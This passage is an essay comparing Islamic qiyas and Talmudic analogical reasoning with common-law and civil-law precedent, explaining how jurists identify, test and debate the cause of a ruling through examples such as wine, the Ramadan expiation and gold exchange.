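# Analogical reasoning in Islamic and Talmudic law as a model for precedent

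## What are qiyas and Talmudic reasoning from cases?

Islamic law and Jewish law both rest on revealed texts that do not cover every situation. The Qur'an has a rule about wine but none that names date liquor, and the Torah (the five books of Moses) often has no direct answer to a practical question. Jurists in both traditions therefore developed ways to apply a known ruling to a situation that no text mentions. The Islamic method is qiyas. Jewish law has a set of rules for interpreting scripture and, separately, a looser practice of comparing one matter with another. All of these methods start from a source case, whose ruling the jurist knows, and a new case, which needs a ruling. Most also depend on an operative feature, which is the feature of the source case that its ruling is based on.

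### Islamic law and its four sources

Fiqh is Islamic law as jurists have worked it out from revelation. It covers worship as well as partnership, neighborly conduct and homicide. The theory behind it, usul al-fiqh ("the roots of jurisprudence"), deals with what counts as a source of law and how a jurist may reason from it.

Most Sunni jurists recognize four sources of law. The first is the Qur'an, and the second is the Sunna, the words and conduct of the Prophet Muhammad as handed down in reports. The third is ijma, or consensus, in theory that of the whole Muslim community but in practice mostly that of its scholars. The fourth is qiyas. According to *The Islamic Legal Tradition* (2012), Shi'i jurists and a minority of Sunnis use reason instead of qiyas.

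The earliest known treatise on how these sources relate is the *Risala* of al-Shafi'i (767–820), whose followers formed one of the four surviving Sunni schools of law. Qiyas is older than the treatise, and some early examples were crude. *Islamic and Talmudic Jurisprudence* (Wegner, 1982) describes an argument that a thief must steal at least five dirhams before the Qur'anic penalty of losing a hand applies, because a hand has five fingers. The argument did not displace local custom, which had fixed the minimum at ten dirhams in the Iraqi city of Kufa and at three in Medina. Jurists did accept a second analogy, which set the minimum bride-price at those same customary sums on the theory that a bride should receive at least as much before giving up her virginity as a thief must take before losing a hand. The five-finger argument rests only on a matching number, so it is easy to see why later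 jurists wanted a stated test for what two cases must share.

Muslim jurists needed a method like qiyas. Hallaq (1985), in *The Logic of Legal Reasoning in Religious and Non-Religious Cultures*, points out that the Qur'an came to Muhammad piecemeal, in response to needs that arose during his mission, and that the Sunna grew in a similar way. Both therefore contain many rulings on specific matters and few general principles. Hallaq concludes that Islamic law is largely case law, though its cases come from revelation and not from courts.

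### The four parts of a qiyas

The textbook example concerns date liquor. Rahman, Iqbal and Soufi (2019), in *Inferences by Parallel Reasoning in Islamic Jurisprudence*, set out its four elements:

- the source case (asl, "root"), which is grape wine;
- the new case (far', "branch"), which is date liquor;
- the ruling (hukm), which is prohibition;
- the effective cause ('illa), which is the power to intoxicate.

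A jurist who wants to know whether date liquor is lawful looks for a related case already settled in the sources, and finds wine, which is prohibited. He then asks which feature of wine is the cause of the prohibition. If the cause is that wine intoxicates, he extends the prohibition to date liquor, because it intoxicates too. The hard step is choosing the cause. Wine also comes from grapes and has a particular smell, and if either of those were the cause, date liquor might be lawful. Jurists developed several tests for identifying the cause, such as asking whether the ruling disappears when the feature does.

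The effective cause also separates a qiyas from an ordinary syllogism. *Rational Force of Analogy/Qiyās in Law* (Komath, 2025) follows the account of al-Ghazali (d. 1111), a jurist and logician. For al-Ghazali, the source case and the new case resemble two premises, but no conclusion follows from them alone; the shared cause warrants applying the ruling in one to the other. The jurist has to extract that cause by argument, so the soundness of the result depends on how well he does so. According to al-Jassas, a tenth-century Hanafi jurist, the ruling in the source case is certain, but the ruling in the new case is only probable, and another jurist may contest it.

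Jurists don't need qiyas where a text already states a general rule. Hallaq observes that once a jurist has established that the Qur'an prohibits intoxicants as a class, the prohibition of whisky and vodka follows by deduction. The date-liquor argument is therefore a qiyas only for someone who reads the text as prohibiting grape wine specifically.

Al-Shafi'i allowed a second kind of qiyas, which relies on resemblance instead of an identified cause. When a new case looks somewhat like two known things, the jurist attaches it to the one it resembles more. Later theorists added inference by indication, in which the two cases share parallel rulings that suggest a common ground no one can state. Rahman and colleagues report a ranking in which cause-based qiyas is strongest, followed by indication and then resemblance. The Hanafi school accepted only the cause-based kind.

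"Analogy", the usual English translation, is also too narrow. Hallaq counts several other arguments as qiyas, including the a fortiori inference, which extends a ruling to a case where it applies with even more force. For example, jurists infer from the Qur'an's ban on saying "fie" to one's parents that beating them is also prohibited. They have little need to search for a shared feature, because beating is plainly worse than saying "fie".

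### The Talmud and its two practices

Jewish tradition recognizes an oral law alongside the written Torah. Around 200 CE, Rabbi Judah the Prince edited a compilation of its rules, the Mishnah, in six divisions by subject: agriculture, sabbath and festivals, marriage and divorce, civil damages, sacrifices, and ritual purity. Later rabbis' discussions of the Mishnah make up the Gemara, and the two together form the Talmud. There is a Palestinian Talmud and a longer, more authoritative Babylonian one, which Wegner says reached its final form in the sixth century. Halakha means both Jewish law as a whole and any single binding ruling. In a dispute, the halakha follows the majority, but the editors also recorded the dissenter's name and opinion.

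In *Medical frontiers in Jewish law*, Washofsky distinguishes two kinds of reasoning in this literature that look alike. One is the interpretation of scripture by listed rules (midot), which link the oral law to verses of the Torah. Tradition credits seven such rules to Hillel, a sage of the first century BCE, and an expanded list of thirteen to Rabbi Ishmael. Some have little to do with comparing cases, such as the rules for how a general phrase and a specific one limit each other, or how to take a word's meaning from its context. Others are comparisons. The kal va-chomer is the Talmudic a fortiori inference, from a lighter case to a graver one or the reverse. A binyan av treats one or more cases as a model for others.

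A heqqesh, whose name will matter below, is a comparison in which two things stand side by side in a verse and the rabbis apply the same rules to both. Deuteronomy 6:7 commands Israelites to speak of God's words "when thou liest down and when thou risest up". The rabbis inferred from this pairing, Wegner explains, that the rules for reciting the Shema (a daily declaration of faith) are the same at night as in the morning. A heqqesh of this kind differs from a cause-based qiyas in that the inference rests on the position of evening and morning in the verse, and no one has to say what they have in common.

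The other practice, comparing one matter to another, answers a new question by starting from a rule or case that rabbis have already decided. Rabbis used it in the Talmud and still use it today. It has no official list of permitted moves. In outline it is ordinary legal analogy, which Washofsky divides into four steps: identify the problem, find a decided case that seems a suitable starting point, set out the similarities and differences, and judge whether the similarities are sufficient. In his example, a small boy whose older brother may stay up until nine cites his brother's bedtime as the source case and argues that both are children of the same family. A parent who replies that one of them is older accepts the source case but disputes what follows from it. Rabbinic authorities regard skill at such comparisons as central to being a sage, but they are also wary of it, and a passage in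 the Talmud warns students against drawing analogies from rulings they have received.

Qiyas resembles the listed rules in that it begins from revelation, and the comparison of matters in that it is used to settle cases nobody has settled before.

The resemblances have led several scholars to suspect borrowing, which is plausible but unproven. Schacht (1950), in *Origins of Muhammadan Jurisprudence*, derived qiyas from heqqesh and called its foreign origin certain, because the Aramaic root has a concrete meaning, "to beat together", while the Arabic one has none. Wegner proposed that the Arabic verb came from a misreading of maqqish, the verb form common in the Talmud. Its root is n-q-sh, but the n vanishes in that form, so a reader more at home in Arabic could have mistaken the root for q-y-sh. She adds that the early law school at Kufa was close to the Talmudic academies of Sura and Pumbedita.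 But Wegner describes the wider case for borrowing as strong but circumstantial, and Schacht's "certain" overstates the evidence. Joseph David, in *Legal Comparability and Cultural Identity*, thinks a Hebrew origin probable but notes that the word had a general sense in Arabic before it had a legal one, and refers readers to a 1980 article by A. Hasan that rejects the derivation. If the word was already current, jurists could have taken it from their own language. Even if the word was borrowed, that would not prove that the method was, and some of the overlap may have an older common source, since Hillel's rules possibly owe something to Greek rhetoric.

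### How both differ from common law

Common-law judges also reason from old cases to new ones, but their source cases have a different legal status from those in the Islamic and Talmudic traditions. In English or American law, the source case is an earlier court's judgment. Under the doctrine of stare decisis, a later court should decide a similar case the same way, and it must follow the ratio decidendi, the ground on which the earlier decision rested. In qiyas, the source case is a ruling from the Qur'an, the Sunna or consensus. The Talmudic rules of interpretation start from a verse. Only the Jewish practice of comparing matters regularly starts from decided cases, and it can equally start from a settled rule.

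In both systems, the power to extend a ruling comes from learning rather than a seat on a court, so David describes the source of legitimacy as epistemological rather than institutional. Muslim jurists explained this with the example of a traveler who must pray facing Mecca but cannot see it. Mecca has a definite location, and the traveler must work out its direction from the stars and other signs. Similarly, God's law already contains an answer to a new case, and the jurist must look for it by ijtihad, the independent reasoning of a qualified scholar. On this view, a judge's error does not change the law, and the next judge has to look again.

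Similarly, past rulings in Jewish law can persuade a rabbinical court without binding it. Washofsky, in *Re-examining progressive halakhah*, quotes the legal scholar Zerach Warhaftig, who holds that a judge may and even must study earlier decisions and consult those more learned, "but the decision is his and his alone". Washofsky calls this the conventional wisdom and asks how much precedent constrains judges nonetheless. Komath locates the authority to make Islamic law in a slow collective process within the legal schools, whose jurists settle over time which norms hold. A single judgment carries little weight until other jurists adopt it.

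Common-law precedent is less rigid than the doctrine alone suggests. In 1966 the House of Lords, then the highest British court, announced that it would depart from its own earlier decisions when that seemed right. Lawyers also disagree about how to find a ratio. Arthur Goodhart looked for it in the facts that the first judge treated as material, while Julius Stone held that every precedent contains several possible ratios and that the later court chooses among them on grounds of policy and justice. For Hallaq, the deepest contrast with Islamic law is that a common-law court may adjust the ratio to changed social conditions, whereas the Muslim jurist must find the cause in the sources and has some freedom only where they are ambiguous. Hallaq adds that this holds "at least in theory", which matters because one way to test for an effective cause is to consider what benefit the ruling secures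 or what harm it prevents.

### The comparison with civil law

Continental European civil law may be a better comparison than common law, because its courts work mainly from legislation and its judgments have less formal authority. *Parallel Reasoning by Ratio Legis in Contemporary Jurisprudence* (Martínez Cazalla, Menéndez Martín and Rahman, 2019; book chapter 2021) analyzes one common-law case and three Spanish judgments with a logical framework built for qiyas.

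The common-law case, which they took from the legal theorist Scott Brewer, concerned a theft from a passenger's rented cabin on a steamboat. Neither the steamboat's owner nor the passenger had been careless. Earlier courts had held an innkeeper liable for such a theft regardless of fault, but had refused to hold a railroad liable for thefts from open sleeping berths. In Brewer's reconstruction, the inn case supplies the rule that a proprietor is liable if the client takes a room for privacy and this gives the proprietor a tempting opportunity to steal from the client. The steamboat cabin meets these conditions, so the steamboat's owner is liable.

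The Spanish judgments decided whether the borrower or the lender must pay a tax on mortgage loans. In 2001 the Supreme Court chose the borrower, reasoning that the loan and mortgage form a single taxable event from which the borrower benefits. In 2006 it chose the borrower again, this time reasoning that the tax falls on whoever acquires the right, and that the right in question is the loan. In 2018 it reversed itself, holding that the lender must pay because the mortgage is what the parties must register and only the lender has an interest in registering it. Each time the judges were looking for the feature that makes one party liable for the tax, as a jurist looks for an effective cause.

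From this, Martínez Cazalla and colleagues cautiously concluded that the court in the civil-law judgments uses particular cases to understand and settle a general law, whereas a common-law court uses a general rule to decide the case at hand. Some civil-law patterns of argument might therefore be closer to Islamic jurisprudence than common-law ones are. The distinction is a good one, and it is compatible with Hallaq's description of Islamic law as case law, since a jurist can work from particular cases to find the rule behind them. But three judgments by one court about one tax are thin evidence for a claim about whole legal families, and the same study finds striking structural similarities between qiyas and Brewer's account of common-law reasoning. Civil law also has a legislature that can rewrite the rule, which neither religious tradition has. The study does not discuss Jewish law. By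 its distinction, the listed Talmudic rules would probably fall on the civil-law side with qiyas, while a rabbi who compares two matters to answer one questioner is reasoning more like the steamboat judge.

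## How do Islamic jurists find the cause of a ruling?

To extend the prohibition of wine, a jurist has to show which feature of wine the prohibition depends on. Legal theorists called the ways of showing this masalik al-ta'lil, "modes of causal justification", and argued about their order. One influential list is in al-Ghazali's manual of legal theory, the *Mustasfa*. As *In Existence and in Nonexistence* (Rahman and Young, 2022) summarizes it, evidence from revealed texts comes first, then consensus, then the jurist's own reasoning, which for al-Ghazali means elimination and suitability. He considers co-presence and co-absence, the test of whether a ruling comes and goes with a feature, an invalid method, though other jurists rated it much more highly.

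The further down the list a jurist has to go, the more the conclusion depends on his own reasoning. A cause stated in revelation can be certain, but one he has reasoned out normally gives him only zann, a belief that one answer is more likely than the others. In Islamic law, zann is enough to act on, provided he has searched properly.

### Causes found in a text or by consensus

The best evidence for a cause is a text that gives the reason for its own ruling, with a word such as "because". *Speculative Analogies Are Not Valid Bases*, a Twelver Shi'i work, gives the example of a report that drinking wine is prohibited because it leads to intoxication. Since the report states the cause, a jurist can prohibit anything else that intoxicates. The work extends the ruling to narcotics and treats this step as a deduction, as Hallaq does when the ruling is extended to whisky and vodka. Twelver Shi'is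 reject any qiyas whose cause is conjectural, so their acceptance of stated causes is a good sign that this method is secure.

A text can also hint at a cause without stating it. The Prophet said that the cat is not ritually impure, and added that cats are among the animals that "go about among you". Mentioning this habit would have little point unless it explained the ruling, so jurists take going about the house as the cause. The modern commentary *Al-Maḥṣūl fī sharḥ Ṣafwat al-uṣūl* extends the ruling to the mouse, which also goes about the house, but notes that scholars disputed the comparison. A hint is weaker evidence than a stated reason because the reader has to infer the causal link and may get it wrong.

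Consensus can establish a cause when scholars agree on the reason for a ruling as well as the ruling itself. The usual example is guardianship. The Qur'an (4:6) requires guardians to hand over orphans' property once the orphans are mature, and jurists agree that a guardian controls the property because the child is a minor. Some defenders of qiyas concluded that a girl who is a minor also needs her guardian's consent to marry. *Speculative Analogies* describes this extension as resting on a perceived similarity between marriage and commercial transactions. That description understates the argument, because a jurist who treats being a minor as the agreed cause only has to show that the bride is a minor. An opponent can still reply that the agreement covers property, not marriage.

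Agreement on a ruling often doesn't settle its cause. Everyone may agree that wine is unlawful, for example, but disagree about why. A jurist then has to work out the cause by reasoning.

### Elimination

Elimination (sabr wa-taqsim) means listing the features of the source case that could be the cause and rejecting all but one. In al-Ghazali's standard form, the argument is that the ruling must have a cause, the only possible causes are the listed features, and all but one of them fail, so the remaining one is the cause. For wine, the list might include its color, its smell, the grapes it comes from and its power to intoxicate.

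The argument depends on the ruling having a discoverable cause and on the list of possible causes being complete. Al-Ghazali admits that a jurist may overlook the real cause. He says the jurist must search as well as he can, and a critic who thinks the list has a gap must name the missing feature so that both can examine it. This rule for inquiry and debate can't guarantee that the list is complete, but it stops a critic from defeating every argument merely by saying that something might be missing.

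A jurist also needs a reason to rule out each feature, so elimination is only as reliable as the test used to do so. Komath notes that al-Ghazali demands a proof for each exclusion but never explicitly ties elimination to particular tests. In his worked examples, the proof is usually either that the ruling does not follow the feature or that the feature has no suitable connection with the ruling.

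### Co-presence and co-absence

In the test called dawaran, a jurist has to confirm that the ruling is present in every case with a given feature (co-presence, or tard) and absent in every case without it (co-absence, or 'aks).

Fresh grape juice is lawful, becomes unlawful when it ferments into wine, and becomes lawful again when the wine turns to vinegar. All three liquids come from the same grapes, so the grapes can't explain the change. The power to intoxicate appears when the drink becomes unlawful and disappears when it becomes lawful again, so jurists can infer that it is the cause of the prohibition.

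Abu Ishaq al-Shirazi (1003–1083), a jurist of the Shafi'i school, made this test central to his theory of qiyas. The test detects what he called ta'thir, the "efficiency" of a feature in producing a ruling. It is appealing because it lets a jurist work from rulings already in the sources without having to speculate about God's purposes. Later theorists applied the test to nature as well as law, and treated the link between intoxication and prohibition much like the link between sunrise and daytime.

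Al-Ghazali attacks the test in stages, beginning with co-presence alone. Finding the ruling wherever the feature occurs shows only that no counterexample has been found. He compares this to arguing that Zayd must be learned because nothing proves him ignorant, when one could equally argue that he must be ignorant because nothing proves him learned. A defender might answer that the feature regularly brings "its" ruling with it. Al-Ghazali replies that by saying "its", the defender assumes what he has to prove. All anyone has observed is that the feature and the ruling occur together, and rulings also occur together with the rising of a star or a gust of wind.

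He thinks the argument still fails when co-absence is added, and he gives wine's peculiar odor as a counterexample. The odor appears when the juice becomes wine and disappears when the wine becomes vinegar, so it is present and absent along with the ruling, but it is not the cause. A feature can coincide with a ruling because it always accompanies the real cause, is one part of a compound cause, or is a condition the cause needs in order to operate. The pattern of rulings is the same in each case.

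Al-Ghazali adds that a legal cause does not have to satisfy co-absence, because the same ruling can have more than one cause. A drink may be unlawful because it intoxicates or because someone stole it. Stolen water is unlawful even though it does not intoxicate, but this does not show that intoxication is irrelevant to the prohibition of wine.

Many qualified jurists nevertheless found the test convincing. Since a jurist must follow what he judges most likely, al-Ghazali had to explain how they could be wrong. He reports that "the Qadi", probably the theologian al-Baqillani, answered that the method is valid only for those it persuades. Al-Ghazali rejects this because he thinks a jurist may rely on his belief only after completing the investigation, and one who stops after observing that two things occur together has not completed it.

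He does accept the test in combination with elimination. Once a jurist has listed the candidate causes and ruled out the rivals, al-Ghazali regards co-presence as sufficient even without co-absence. Komath lists co-presence and co-absence among al-Ghazali's three working operations, but the passage that Rahman and Young translate from the *Mustasfa* supports this only when the test is combined with elimination.

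Al-Ghazali seems to be right, at least about wine. If two features always appear and disappear together, more observations of the same kind cannot show which one is the cause. Avicenna had noted a related limit in medicine. Repeated experience shows that the plant scammony purges bile, but not how, so he confined the finding to "our lands", where people had observed it. Komath describes a further difficulty for jurists. The test needs several decided cases, or several variations on one case, but revelation often supplies only a single ruling. Jurists then turn to suitability.

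### Suitability and the five protected interests

A feature is suitable (munasib) if attaching the ruling to it would secure a benefit or prevent a harm. Al-Ghazali counts only benefits that serve five interests he takes revelation to protect: religion, life, intellect, lineage and property. Familiar rules protect each of these. For example, retaliation for murder protects life, and the penalty for theft protects property.

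He also ranks the protection a rule gives. Necessities rank highest, because without them one of the five interests would be in danger. Needs come next, and make life easier to bear. *Identifying ‘Illat through Munasabah in Islamic Law* (Hasballah, Darna and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of the concession that excuses a sick person from fasting. Refinements rank lowest, and make conduct more seemly. A feature connected with a necessity is a stronger candidate for the cause than one connected with a refinement.

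This test lets al-Ghazali separate wine's odor from its power to intoxicate. A strong smell threatens none of the five interests, whereas intoxication damages the intellect. In his *Shifāʾ al-ghalīl fī bayān al-shubah waʾl-mukhīl wa-masālik al-taʿlīl* (1971), a work on identifying causes, he places the prohibition of wine in the grade of rules that no law concerned with human welfare could do without, because worldly and religious affairs both depend on the intellect. He also makes the sweeping claim that no religion has ever permitted intoxicants, although he concedes that some have permitted an amount too small to intoxicate. This concession shows that he is concerned with the effect on the mind rather than the liquid itself.

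How much weight a suitable feature carries depends on whether the rest of the law supports it. Hasballah and colleagues distinguish three kinds in al-Ghazali's theory:

- An effective feature (mu'aththir) is one that a text or consensus has already identified as the cause. The jurist doesn't need suitability to find it.
- An agreeable feature (mula'im) serves a purpose that also appears behind other rulings. Hardship is the standard example. It explains why a sick person may put off fasting, and also why a woman does not have to make up the many prayers she misses during menstruation.
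- An isolated feature (gharib) serves a sensible purpose in one ruling but has no parallel elsewhere.

An agreeable feature has something like independent confirmation, since several rulings point to the same purpose. An isolated feature rests on a single ruling and the jurist's sense of what that ruling is for. Al-Ghazali still thinks an isolated feature can give some qualified jurists a reasonable belief about the cause, but he denies that bare co-presence can. He ranks the isolated feature higher because it provides a reason for the ruling. For example, the harm intoxication does to the mind is a reason for the prohibition, while a smell that comes and goes with the prohibition is a coincidence that still needs explaining.

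However, suitability relies heavily on judgment. Jurists can usually agree on whether vinegar is lawful, but find it harder to agree on which harm a ruling was meant to prevent, and a clever jurist can think of a benefit for almost any feature. Al-Ghazali sought to limit this by accepting only interests that revelation supports. Opponents in debate also had ways of attacking a proposed cause.

### Resemblance

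Resemblance between two cases (shabah) is the last resort for a jurist who can't identify a cause. Rahman and Young note that the features the cases share may have no causal role.

The classic example of reasoning by resemblance comes from the law of slavery. Someone accidentally kills a slave whose market value is higher than the fixed compensation for killing a free man. The killer owes the full value if the slave counts as property, but no more than the fixed sum if the slave counts as a person. A slave is like a free man in having religious duties and like property in being bought and sold. A jurist can weigh the likenesses on each side, but he has not identified a cause that would show which set matters more. Even jurists who accept resemblance therefore rank it below elimination and suitability.

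### A count with wine

Decided cases can narrow the possible causes of a ruling, but jurists need suitability to choose among those that remain. Suppose a jurist considers four features of a red grape wine: it intoxicates, comes from grapes, is red and is pungent. Each feature is either part of the cause or not, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 possible combinations, including the empty one, which would make every drink unlawful. If the only known ruling is that this wine is unlawful, all 16 fit, because the wine has all four features.

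| Drink | Intoxicating | From grapes | Red | Pungent | Ruling | Combinations left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grape wine | yes | yes | yes | yes | unlawful | 16 |
| Vinegar from that wine | no | yes | yes | yes | lawful | 8 |
| Date wine | yes | no | no | yes | unlawful | 2 |

The jurist then considers the vinegar, which is also red, pungent and made from grapes, but doesn't intoxicate and is lawful. If the cause were any combination without intoxication, the vinegar would be unlawful, so the jurist rules out those eight. The remaining eight are intoxication alone and intoxication with one or more of the other three features.

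The next case is a date wine that is pungent and intoxicating but neither red nor made from grapes. Suppose that a text or consensus already makes it unlawful. (In the textbook qiyas, date liquor is the new case, so a jurist could not use it as evidence.) If redness or grapes were part of the cause, the prohibition would not apply to the date wine. The only remaining candidates are intoxication alone and intoxication together with pungency.

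The rulings on vinegar and date wine don't settle whether the cause is intoxication alone or intoxication combined with a pungent smell. For that, the jurist would need a ruling on a drink that intoxicates but has no pungent smell. Without one, he asks what pungency contributes to the purpose of the prohibition. Pungency harms none of the five interests, and an odorless spirit would damage the mind just as much as a pungent one. Including pungency in the cause would exempt the odorless spirit without protecting anyone. The jurist therefore settles on intoxication alone and prohibits the odorless spirit too.

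The two steps of the count depend on different assumptions. When the jurist uses vinegar, he assumes that the ruling is present wherever the complete cause is present (co-presence). When he uses date wine, he assumes that the ruling is absent wherever the cause is absent (co-absence). Al-Ghazali denies that a legal cause must satisfy co-absence. If he is right, grape wine and date wine could be unlawful for different reasons, so the jurist could learn nothing about grape wine from date wine, and eight combinations would remain instead of two. He would then have to rely mainly on suitability, dismissing redness and grapes as he dismissed pungency, by arguing that neither makes a drink more harmful.

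The result also depends on how the jurist describes the features. Vinegar is pungent, but it lacks the particular odor of wine. Suppose he lists that odor instead of pungency, and the date wine has it too. Vinegar now rules out only the four combinations of grapes and redness, including the empty one, and leaves 12. Date wine reduces these to three: intoxication, the odor, and both together. The odor alone therefore remains a possible cause, which is al-Ghazali's objection to relying on co-presence and co-absence.

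Rahman and Young compare this process to what philosophers call inference to the best explanation, which means accepting the hypothesis that explains the evidence better than its rivals. The comparison works as long as "best" includes more than fitting the cases. Both surviving combinations fit the three rulings perfectly, so the jurist prefers the one that makes better sense as law.

### Extracting, refining and verifying a cause

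Jurists also classify their work by how much they already know about the cause, as extracting, refining or verifying it. They call the cause the manat, the thing a ruling "hangs" on.

Jurists use extraction (takhrij al-manat) when the source case gives a ruling without a clear reason. *Al-Maḥṣūl* describes three steps: the jurist works out the possible causes, weighs them against each other, and applies the one he prefers to the new case. The wine count is an example of extraction. Jurists use refining (tanqih al-manat) when the source case includes the cause but mixes it with other details. The jurist removes the irrelevant details until he is sure of the cause, then applies it to the new case.

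Once the cause is settled, the jurist has to establish whether the new case contains it, a step called verification (tahqiq al-manat). If the cause is intoxication, the jurist asks whether this particular drink intoxicates. Verification is also needed where no analogy is involved. A father owes his child sufficient support, for instance, and a judge has to decide what sum is sufficient for this child in this town.

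The three operations met different degrees of opposition. Al-Ghazali says that nobody disputed verification, which every legal system needs in order to apply its rules to facts. He reports that most opponents of qiyas also accepted refining. Extraction was controversial because the jurist proposes a cause that no text mentions. *Al-Maḥṣūl* similarly makes the strength of a qiyas depend on how apparent the cause is in the source case and how far the jurist can confirm it in the new one.

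### The man who broke his fast in Ramadan

The standard example of refining is a report about a man who confessed to the Prophet that he had intercourse with his wife while fasting in Ramadan. The Prophet told him to make expiation. According to About Islam, this meant freeing a slave or, if he couldn't, fasting for two consecutive months or, if he couldn't do that either, feeding sixty poor people. The man could do none of these. In Tahir's version, someone then brought a basket of dates, and the Prophet told the man to give them to charity. The man protested that no household in Medina was poorer than his own. The Prophet laughed and told him to feed his family with the dates.

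The text connects the expiation with what the man did, since the Prophet imposed it in direct response to the confession. But the story contains many details, and the jurist has to decide which of them matter. The fatwa website IslamQA lists several that jurists agree in stripping away:

- The man was an Arab. A Turk or a Persian who did the same would owe the same expiation.
- The woman was his wife. The expiation also applies to intercourse with a slave woman or to unlawful intercourse.
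- He regretted what he had done. His regret has nothing to do with why he owed expiation.

The man's ancestry does not affect the ruling because the duty to fast in Ramadan is the same for Muslims of every ancestry. Nor does it matter that the woman was his wife. Intercourse with a wife is lawful at night but requires expiation by day, so intercourse that is never lawful should require at least as much. His regret is also irrelevant because it came after the act that made expiation due.

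The jurists disagreed about whether the cause was intercourse specifically. Al-Shafi'i and Ahmad ibn Hanbal, the founder of the Hanbali school, held that it was. Abu Hanifa and Malik, the founders of the Hanafi and Maliki schools, held that the cause was deliberately violating the sanctity of the Ramadan fast, and that intercourse was only one way of doing so. On their reading, the man's having done it by intercourse is as incidental as his being an Arab, so someone who deliberately eats at noon during the fast owes the same expiation.

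The practical difference is large. According to ShiaVault's *Fasting According To the Five Schools of Islamic Law*, all the schools agree that deliberate eating breaks the fast and that the person must make up the day. A Shafi'i or a Hanbali owes only that day. A Hanafi who has no slave to free and is fit enough to fast must also fast for two consecutive months. ShiaVault lists the Twelver Shi'is with the Hanafis, so one can evidently reach this result without accepting Sunni qiyas.

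The Shafi'is have an argument for limiting the expiation to intercourse. Al-Ghazali suggests that sexual desire, once aroused, is too strong for religious scruple alone to restrain, so the law adds a heavy expiation as a deterrent. Hunger during a fast is easier to resist. On this view, intercourse has its own suitable connection with the expiation, and ignoring it would discard part of the reason for the ruling. The Hanafis and Malikis can answer that the expiation protects the fast, and that a person who eats on purpose shows the same contempt for the fast.

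Decided cases cannot settle whether the penance is for intercourse or for deliberately violating the fast, because the man's act in the report was both. A ruling on deliberate eating would show which is the cause, but that is the ruling in dispute. Suitability settled the question for wine, but it does not here, because each side can describe a sensible purpose for the penance.

The example also shows that jurists disagreed about where qiyas begins. Hanafis do not permit qiyas in matters of expiation, but they extend this expiation from intercourse to eating. Al-Ghazali notes that Abu Hanifa called this step istidlal, or inference, instead. On this view, a jurist who refines a cause is working out what the original ruling already covered rather than extending it to something new. That distinction is hard to maintain for deliberate eating, since the Shafi'is read the same report as covering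 only intercourse.

### Conditions on a valid cause

A cause must be usable in law as well as supported by evidence. Theorists commonly require that it be observable (zahir). A valid sale requires both parties' consent, but consent is a state of mind, so jurists rely on the spoken offer and acceptance. Theorists also require that a cause be stable (mundabit), meaning it does not vary much with the person or the circumstances. Intoxication meets this condition reasonably well, because a drink's effect on ordinary drinkers is well known. Hardship does not, because the same journey can exhaust one traveler and hardly trouble another.

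Both conditions lead jurists to favor a definite trigger over the purpose behind the ruling, though theorists disagreed about how far to take this preference. Hasballah and colleagues read al-Ghazali as relatively permissive, because the causes he derives from suitability are often purposes with no concrete form.

A third condition is that the cause can extend (muta'addi), meaning that it also occurs outside the source case. Qiyas requires this because a feature found only in the source case can't extend the ruling to a new one. Jurists disagreed about whether such a feature can still be the cause of the ruling in the source case itself. The Shafi'is, including al-Ghazali, held that it can, while the Hanafis generally accepted it only if a text or consensus identified it as the cause.

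The jurists' standard example is the rule for exchanging gold and silver. A report from the Prophet requires people who exchange gold for gold, or silver for silver, to exchange equal amounts. The Hanafis held that the cause was that people sell these metals by weight, and extended the rule to other goods sold by weight, such as iron. The Shafi'is held that the cause was that gold and silver serve as money and set the prices of other things. They thought this was true of nothing else at the time, so they could not extend the rule to other goods.

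Hanafi jurists object that a cause found only in the cases the text already covers is useless. The text establishes the ruling for gold and silver, and a jurist infers a cause only to apply the ruling elsewhere. If the cause doesn't occur elsewhere, he has speculated about God's reasons and gained nothing. Al-Ghazali replies that a jurist first establishes the cause and only then looks for it in other cases, so its occurrence elsewhere can't be a condition of its being the cause. Such a cause is also useful because people accept a ruling more readily when they understand its purpose. And a jurist who knows that the rule applies to gold because it is money has a reason not to extend it to iron.

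Al-Ghazali's order of inquiry seems sounder, because whether a cause extends to new cases can depend on facts that change. Many modern jurists apply the rules for gold and silver to paper currency, reasoning that it now serves as money.

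## How is a proposed cause attacked and defended?

A qiyas gives only a probable result, so a jurist who proposed a cause had to be ready to defend it. Jadal, or dialectic, trained him to do this. Its manuals list the objections an opponent can raise and the answers to each. Al-Ghazali, who wrote a manual called the *Muntakhal*, held that its purpose was to test whether a probable argument could withstand objections.

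Historians disagree about where jadal came from. *Jadal and Qiyās in the Fifth/Eleventh Century* (Siddiqui, 2019) reports that Hallaq traces it to Greek works translated into Arabic in the ninth century, while Larry Miller thinks jurists took it from Islamic theology. Walter Young argues that it grew out of the jurists' own earlier debates.

### What each side must prove

A debate has a proponent, who holds an opinion, and an opponent, who questions him. Al-Shirazi divided debate into four steps. The opponent asks for the proponent's ruling, asks for his evidence, objects to that evidence, and finally offers counter-arguments and an opinion of his own.

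The burden of proof starts with the proponent. His opponent can refuse a premise without disproving it, and the proponent must then support it. *Defeasible Reasoning in Islamic Legal Theory* (Komath 2024) lists four premises the opponent can refuse when the two sides are debating the ruling in a new case: that the source case has the ruling, that it has the proposed feature, that this feature is the cause, and that the new case has the feature too.

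An opponent who does more than refuse a premise takes on his own burden of proof. If he claims that a counterexample exists, he has to produce it. If he claims that the two cases differ, he has to show that the difference affects the ruling.

Debaters also argued about these burdens. When al-Shirazi visited Nishapur in about 1083, he debated al-Juwayni, al-Ghazali's teacher. Al-Juwayni held that someone who discovers he prayed in the wrong direction must repeat the prayer, just as if he had prayed at the wrong time. Al-Shirazi objected that direction is the less strict condition, since a soldier in battle may disregard the direction of prayer but not its time. Al-Juwayni replied that two cases need to share only the cause of the ruling, and that qiyas would be impossible if they had to match in every respect.

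Al-Shirazi then said he did not accept that the two cases shared a cause. Al-Juwayni called this one of the best questions an opponent can ask, but refused to answer it, saying al-Shirazi should have asked it openly at the start. Al-Shirazi replied that he had been free either to demand proof of the cause or to point to something that showed it was wrong. Al-Juwayni's rule would stop an opponent from switching to a new objection whenever one fails. But al-Shirazi's objection was not really new. If the law excuses mistakes about direction more readily than mistakes about time, that is already a reason to doubt that one cause covers both.

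A proponent loses if he cannot answer an objection, and a debate can end with either side conceding. According to Siddiqui, historians of jadal think this willingness to concede separated proper disputation from sophistry. Losing a debate does not prove the argument wrong because, as al-Ghazali observed, a debater who falls silent may only lack the information he needs to reply. If both positions survive, jurists weigh them and prefer the stronger one, without ruling out that the other is right.

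### The nine objections

In the later article on al-Ghazali's logic, Komath reconstructs nine main objections from the *Muntakhal*. Writers on jadal (dialectic) recognized more than fifty-five, counting all the variants.

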